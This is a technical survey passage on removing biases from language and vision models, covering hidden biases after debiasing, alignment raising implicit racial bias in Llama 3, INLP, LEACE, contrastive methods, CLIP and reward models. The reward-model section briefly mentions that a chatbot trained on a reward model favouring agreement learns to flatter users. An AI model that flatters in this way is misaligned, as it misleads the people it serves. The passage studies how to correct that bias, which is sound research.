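Both probes and challenge sets test for biases that somebody has already identified. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) studied what happens to unidentified biases when a model is debiased. They built six tasks, each with two planted biases, and debiased BERT against only one of the two.

In one task, the model had to decide whether two words were synonyms or antonyms. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The known bias was a change of verb between the two sentences. Changing "hate" to "like" usually signalled entailment, and changing it to "love" signalled its absence. The hidden bias was an opening phrase, "What we think" or "What we believe", which was the same in both sentences when one entailed the other.

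Ravichander and colleagues measured reliance on a bias as the probability that the model's prediction matches the label the bias points to. A model that ignores the bias would score about 0.5. For the verbs, reliance fell from 0.902 to between 0.418 and 0.495 after debiasing, so the debiasing would look successful on the usual kind of challenge set. The table gives reliance on the hidden bias in all six tasks, averaged over five runs.

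| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is greater | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Which sum is greater | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Statements with "and" and "or" | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
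| Pronouns that require common sense | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden bias in every task. Confidence regularisation increased it in three tasks and reduced it in the other three. Accuracy on synonym pairs without either bias barely changed, from 67.6% for the ordinary model to between 66.6% and 70.1% after debiasing, so debiasing had mostly replaced one shortcut with another.

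The shift was often largest where the real task was hardest. On the divisibility and common-sense pronoun tasks, BERT scored about 50% on unbiased examples with or without debiasing. It still failed when Ravichander and colleagues removed the hidden bias from the data, so that the only shortcut left was the one they were debiasing against. If a model can't learn the intended feature, it can only use another shortcut or guess when one is taken away.

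The tasks are artificial, with clean labels and at most two biases, and real datasets probably offer less convenient substitutes for the known bias. Experiments with DeBERTa-large led to the same conclusions. The results also suggest that probing has a practical limit, because even if the known bias became impossible to extract, a model could still depend entirely on a bias nobody had thought to probe for.

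### When encoding less goes with more bias

In the cases so far, a more extractable bias has been harmless at best and dangerous at worst. But one model seems to have become more biased because it represented a social attribute less. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, with a version that had gone through alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and teaches it to avoid harmful answers.

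They wrote 9,232 prompts about Black and white people in two styles. With explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". With implicit prompts, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words like "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model should score near 0% on the explicit prompts, because it would reject the stereotypes, and about 50% on the implicit ones, because it would match the words at random.

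Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. The aligned model's implicit bias was 38.5% when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white". It was 93.6% when the prompts made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, almost the same as without clarification.

This suggested that the aligned model was representing "black" and "white" as colours. To check, Sun and colleagues took the internal vectors for these words from the smaller Llama 3 8B and inserted them into a new prompt about whether a placeholder referred to race or colour. They subtracted the change in the probability of "race" from the change in the probability of "color". The result was 0.188 for the aligned model, a clear lean towards colour, and −0.022 for the base model. With names, the aligned model leaned strongly towards race, at −0.345.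 It could still represent race, but did so less when the wording was ambiguous, which Sun and colleagues think keeps its safety training from taking effect.

They tested that explanation by making the aligned 8B model represent race more. Replacing its vectors for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt explicitly about race lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms lowered implicit bias to 42.4%. It also reduced this smaller model's explicit bias from 61.1% to as little as 0.5%.

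Replacing the vectors gives cleaner evidence than fine-tuning, though its effect was smaller. Some of the fine-tuning examples described racial discrimination at work, so the model may have learned to talk about racism as well as to recognise race. Replacing the vectors adds no such text. After all the layers were fine-tuned, the model also failed to give a clear answer to 16.8% of questions from a standard bias benchmark, up from 0.7%. Fine-tuning only the early layers kept that figure to 3.7%.

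The finding comes from one family of models and depends on two words with a double meaning. If a model takes "black" as a colour, matching it with "revolver" is not clearly a judgement about people. Sun and colleagues count it as bias because a reader could reasonably take it as one. They didn't measure compression, so nobody knows whether race became harder for a probe to extract. If it did, lower extractability would have accompanied more implicit bias, and an auditor who treated low extractability as a sign of fairness would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

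## Can the biased feature be removed without hurting the task?

A new classification head can only bring back a bias that the vectors still contain, so the most direct protection is to delete the biased feature from the vectors. This can have very little effect on task performance when the feature is irrelevant to the label, but when the feature is necessary, as word overlap is for inference, deleting it may also remove information the task depends on.

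### Removal by projection

*Null It Out* (2020) describes a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It starts by training a linear probe for the unwanted property. If w is the probe's weight vector, INLP replaces each vector h with

h′ = h − w (w · h)/(w · w)

This removes the part of h that lies along w, so the probe now gives every input the same score. A new probe can often still predict the property from other directions. INLP trains another probe on the new vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until a probe does no better than chance. For a yes-or-no property, each round removes one dimension.

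An invented example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and both carry gender, but one is noisier:

x₁ = g + noise with a standard deviation of 1

x₂ = g + noise with a standard deviation of 2

Here g is 1 for women and −1 for men. The best linear probe gives x₁ four times as much weight as x₂ and identifies gender correctly 87% of the time. After INLP removes the probe's direction, only the combination x₁ − 4x₂ remains. This equals −3g plus noise, so a second probe can still identify gender correctly 65% of the time. A second round of INLP would remove this combination too, leaving nothing.

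*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs only one step. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ (w · (h − μ))/(w · δ)

where μ is the average vector, δ is the difference between the two groups' average vectors, and w = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. LEACE uses w to estimate how much of the property h contains, as a probe would, but subtracts that amount along δ instead of along w. This gives the two groups the same average vector. In the example, LEACE leaves x₁ − x₂, where g cancels out, so a linear probe falls to chance and one useful dimension survives.

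When two groups have the same average vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest average squared change to the vectors. It needs gender labels to fit the formula but not to apply it to new inputs. The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to counter nonlinear probes by projecting along the gradients of a neural-network probe.

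INLP's many rounds also have a drawback, because each one shrinks the vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings with a single projection along the difference between the group averages. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words, although INLP did better on WEAT.

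### Removing word overlap

Joshi and colleagues used INLP to test whether a model can do its task without a necessary feature. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on subsampled MNLI data and ran INLP on its 1,024-dimensional vectors. As INLP ran, they trained linear classifiers on the projected vectors to predict the feature and the task label. For the task label, they focused on the group that debiasing affected most, such as high-overlap pairs that are not entailments.

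The overlap probe's accuracy and task accuracy on this group both dropped substantially at around 300 rounds. Average accuracy over all examples fell too, but by less. With negation, average accuracy stayed much higher than with overlap, but then it also dropped suddenly. Removing "!!" had no significant effect on the task.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the drop to composite features. If the model represents overlap together with word order, removing all information about overlap also removes the combination it needs to recognise non-entailment. They suggest that the model then relies on the easier examples, which would explain why the drop is largest for the minority group.

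However, 300 rounds of INLP can remove almost 30% of the dimensions, so some of the damage may be unrelated to overlap. The result for "!!" is only a partial control, since INLP may need far fewer rounds to hide such a simple feature. Removing 300 random directions from the same model would be a better control. LEACE might also do less damage than INLP here, since the model may no longer be using overlap by the final layer.

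### Weakening overlap during training

Lyu and colleagues made overlap harder to extract without losing accuracy. They used a form of contrastive learning, which trains a model to give some pairs of examples similar vectors and other pairs dissimilar ones.

Positive pairs, which the method pulls together, have the same label but different biases. To find them, Lyu and colleagues collected the training examples for which TinyBERT, their bias-only model, gave a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6. In these examples, the bias probably points to the wrong answer. They then matched each training example with the 150 least similar examples from this collection that had the same label.

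Negative pairs, which the method pushes apart, have different labels but similar biases. Lyu and colleagues paired each training example with the differently labeled example whose TinyBERT vector was closest. They repeated the search at every epoch with that epoch's TinyBERT, because how easily each bias can be extracted changes during training. They drew further negatives from a queue of stored vectors.

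For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", with full word overlap. A good positive for this pair would be an entailment with little overlap, such as "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors." A good negative would be a non-entailment with full overlap, such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge." The model has to bring the first two pairs together and separate the first from the third, so overlap is a poor basis for arranging them.

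If zᵢ is an example's vector and zⱼ that of a positive, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(zᵢ · zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ/τ)]

where k runs over the negatives. Lyu and colleagues set τ to 0.04, so a negative whose dot product with zᵢ is 0.1 higher than another's counts about 12 times as much. Training therefore concentrates on the negatives that the model currently finds hardest to tell apart from the example. The full loss gives this term a weight of 0.1 and the ordinary classification loss 0.9.

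| Probe | Dataset | Compression, ordinary | Compression, contrastive | Probe accuracy, ordinary | Probe accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | MNLI | 3.29 | 2.79 | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 3.21 | 2.76 | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| Negation | MNLI | 2.44 | 1.88 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Overlap | SNLI | 4.39 | 3.14 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 5.10 | 3.44 | 95.0% | 91.9% |
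| Negation | SNLI | 4.08 | 2.25 | 93.3% | 85.2% |
| Negation | FEVER | 2.57 | 2.21 | 81.8% | 78.3% |

Every bias became harder to extract. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.2% to 68.3%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.2%. Accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, again with no loss on ordinary data.

Most of the gain on HANS comes from how the pairs are chosen. Lyu and colleagues got 63.2% accuracy on HANS with ordinary contrastive learning, which uses neither of their ways of selecting pairs, and about 66% with only one of the two. The result with both may be slightly inflated, because the threshold they used, 0.6, was also the one that did best on HANS. Other thresholds gave between 64.9% and 67.1%.

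These results are compatible with Joshi and colleagues' experiment because Lyu and colleagues' contrastive method removed much less overlap information than INLP did. A probe could still detect overlap in MNLI with 85.4% accuracy, only 3.4 points less than before. The compression score of 2.79 is well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured in BERT before fine-tuning. The contrastive method also weakened overlap while the model could still adjust its other features to compensate, whereas INLP deleted it from a finished model. So a model can evidently do without some of the overlap information in its final vector, but there is no evidence yet that it can do without all of it.

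### Aligning men's and women's vectors

Gender is irrelevant to hair colour, so removing it from a model that recognises blond hair should be easier. Deng and colleagues did this with a penalty on the distance between men's and women's average vectors, computed separately for each hair colour:

penalty = mean over hair colours of ‖average for men − average for women‖² / d

where d is the length of the vectors. They added the penalty, multiplied by 20 in most experiments, to the loss of each training method. It requires gender labels for the training photographs.

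Comparing people with the same hair colour matters because gender and hair colour are correlated. Suppose a vector is (hair, gender), with 1 for blond and −1 for dark, and 1 for women and −1 for men. There are as many women as men, and 75% of women but only 25% of men are blond. If LEACE removes gender without taking hair colour into account, the second number becomes 0 and the first changes as follows:

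| Person | Hair value before | Hair value after |
|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blond man | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dark-haired woman | −1 | −1.5 |
| Dark-haired man | −1 | −0.5 |

The average is now 0 for both women and men, so a linear probe for gender fails on the population as a whole. But among blond people, gender can still be predicted perfectly from the number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes between hiding an attribute overall and hiding it within each value of the task label. Deng and colleagues' penalty is meant to do the second, but it only targets differences in averages, so a probe may still find gender in other differences between the groups.

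The next table shows how the penalty affected their test with a new head trained on biased data. Each cell gives the number without the penalty, then the number with it.

| Original training method | Worst-group accuracy, new biased head | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% → 44.6% | 93.2% → 80.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.8% → 60.0% | 90.6% → 61.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 36.5% → 42.2% | 93.4% → 86.6% |
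| Last-layer retraining | 42.2% → 44.4% | 91.9% → 67.5% |
| GroupDRO | 40.7% → 64.1% | 92.5% → 72.2% |

The penalty helped in every case, and most with GroupDRO. But making gender harder for a probe to detect didn't reliably prevent a biased head from doing badly. Gender was harder to detect with last-layer retraining than with GroupDRO, yet worst-group accuracy was almost 20 points lower. For most methods, further training of the whole network also removed the benefit. After 30 more epochs on the biased data, worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO with the penalty fell from 88.0% to 44.4%, close to the 42.6% without it. Last-layer retraining was the exception, at 63.5% with the penalty and 43.7% without it, although the result with the penalty varied widely between runs.

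Deng and colleagues then used the frozen networks to predict whether people were smiling. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for GroupDRO but lowered it from 71.3% to 68.0% for Just Train Twice. The penalty also removed information about attributes correlated with gender. In the GroupDRO network, probe accuracy fell from 88.4% to 67.8% for lipstick but barely changed for narrow eyes, which are almost unrelated to gender in CelebA.

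Removing a feature is simpler when no task needs it. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues added an artificial watermark to half the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The penalty raised accuracy on a watermark test from 52.6% to 75.6% and left accuracy on ordinary images at 76.0%.

### Incomplete removal in vision-language models

CLIP and similar models place images and captions in a shared vector space, and many people use them without further training. Debiasing them usually means editing the finished vectors. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called SFID, which finds the 100 of CLIP's 512 numbers that best predict an attribute and replaces them with neutral values. A linear probe's accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 94.0% for gender and from 71.4% to 70.9% for race. The attributes were spread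 over many more numbers than SFID had replaced.

They then used INLP to find whole directions and projected them out, adding back a constant to keep the vectors in a normal range. The table gives probe accuracy for all three attributes after they removed one.

| Attribute removed | Directions removed | Gender probe | Race probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
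| Gender | 5 | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| Gender | 10 | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Race | 5 | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
| Race | 10 | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| Age | 5 | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
| Age | 10 | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| (Chance) | – | 50% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Removing five directions eliminated much of the target attribute and left the others almost intact. Removing ten eliminated more, but when the target was race or age, it also badly damaged the other attributes. Every attribute could still be predicted better than chance.

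Better removal made little difference to CLIP's predictions. When the larger CLIP model classified people's occupations, the average gap between groups in how often it predicted an occupation was 11.6 points. SFID, which had hardly affected the probe, reduced that gap to 10.2 points, and removing five directions reduced the gap to 9.9.

Projection can make predictions worse. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested CLIP on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading clues to the type of car. An ordinary linear head on CLIP's vectors had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. With PRISM, which uses a language model to list likely biases and then projects them out, it was 3.2%. Specifying the two biases in advance raised this to only 17.7%. The directions for background and object overlap (cosine similarity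 0.58), and Mertia and colleagues think that removing them also removed information about the cars.

Their alternative resembles Lyu and colleagues' choice of negatives. They looked for pairs of images from different classes with very similar CLIP vectors, and 94.8% of these pairs shared at least one misleading clue, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. They then trained one linear map to push such pairs apart and pull distant images of the same class together, which raised worst-group accuracy to 81.2%. This gain only requires the type of car to become easier to read from the vectors. The background can remain in them, because an invertible linear map deletes no information.

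In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) make a more local change. They identify the attention heads (small components inside each layer) that respond to the background or to gender, and replace each head's output with its average, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They report worst-group accuracy more than 50% higher than with other methods that need no training.

### Language models

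In machine translation, the effect of removing gender information depends on where in the model it is removed. German, Hebrew and Russian mark the gender of many nouns, so a system translating "the doctor" has to choose one. In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024) used 1,584 English sentences in which a pronoun reveals a gender that goes against the stereotype. The original system chose the right gender in 48.1% of cases. Applying LEACE to the vectors the system uses to choose its output words raised accuracy to 53.8% with little harm to translation quality. INLP raised it to 50.7% but made the translations worse. Both methods lowered accuracy to about 43% when applied to the vectors for the English input words.

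Editing only the names of professions that the system represents as a single unit gave the best results. Editing the whole vocabulary produced garbled translations. This is consistent with the distinction between factual and stereotypical gender, because translation still requires factual gender.

When a model makes decisions about people, removing gender information can improve its performance on the task. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) trained a system to score job candidates on data whose target scores had a gender bias. Removing gendered words from the biographies made the shortlist more balanced and helped the system find suitable candidates. If the training scores are biased against women, a system that predicts those scores more accurately will be worse at assessing the candidates.

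Some researchers intervene inside a large language model while it is making the decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, could bring back race and gender biases of up to 12% in models that had looked fair in simpler tests. To reduce them, it turns to directions for race and gender in the model's internal vectors. One such intervention is

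h′ = h + (m − v · h) v

where v is the direction, with length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores along it. Every candidate gets the same score on v, and it is a typical score rather than zero.

Neutralising one direction may not be enough to remove a bias. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified an "expertise" direction in language models and found that strengthening or weakening it changed how often they recommended hiring a candidate. Candidates' scores on this kind of direction differed by race and gender, even where the hiring decisions showed no direct difference. Setting a race direction to its midpoint doesn't guarantee equal expertise scores across races. LEACE would equalise the groups' average scores on every direction at the layer where researchers apply it, but later layers could still create new differences.

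### Reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's possible answers, and those scores guide the chatbot's training. If it scores answers higher for agreeing with the user, the chatbot will learn to flatter. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate the bias from everything else before scoring. They train a network to summarise each text as two sets of numbers from which it can reconstruct the text. The first set may depend on the known bias, while a penalty discourages that dependence in the second. The reward model receives only the second set.

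One test added "Yes, you are right." mostly to good answers in the training data and then varied how often this clue was reliable. Another used shoe reviews in which the positive ones mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

| Reward model | Agreement with the user | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
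| Penalty for changing with the bias | 54% | 34% |
| Separated representation | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Separation helped considerably, but 60% is modest when guessing gives about 50%. A reward model given only the supposedly biased numbers scored 53% on the reviews, so the split had probably left some information about sentiment in them. Ng and colleagues also built the networks from BERT and GPT-2, which are small by current standards.

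The paper defines "bias-free" information as information that is statistically independent of the bias, which limits where the method is suitable. Colour has no bearing on whether a review is positive, so discarding it loses little. But if good answers tend to be longer, a representation that is independent of length would also lose some of what makes them good.

### Remove, weaken or control?

Removal makes most sense for features like "!!" or a watermark, which are irrelevant to the label and have no other use. The simplest method is to delete them from the input, if possible. Otherwise, LEACE is a better first choice than hundreds of rounds of INLP. Developers should also check that the feature is hard to extract among examples with the same label.

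Gender and race are irrelevant to many decisions about people but matter for other tasks. A company that uses a model only to rank job candidates can reasonably remove information about both from its copy, then test that copy with a new head trained on biased data. In a general-purpose model, removing gender everywhere would damage tasks such as translation. A safer approach is to weaken the stereotypes attached to particular words, as Iluz and colleagues did with professions, and to check that the model still treats "she" and "sister" as female.

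Word overlap and negation should stay, because inference depends on them. Developers can control how the model uses them by balancing the data used to train the head and testing it on cases where the shortcut fails. If other people are likely to retrain the head, the contrastive method is worth adding, since it made both features less prominent with no measured loss of accuracy.
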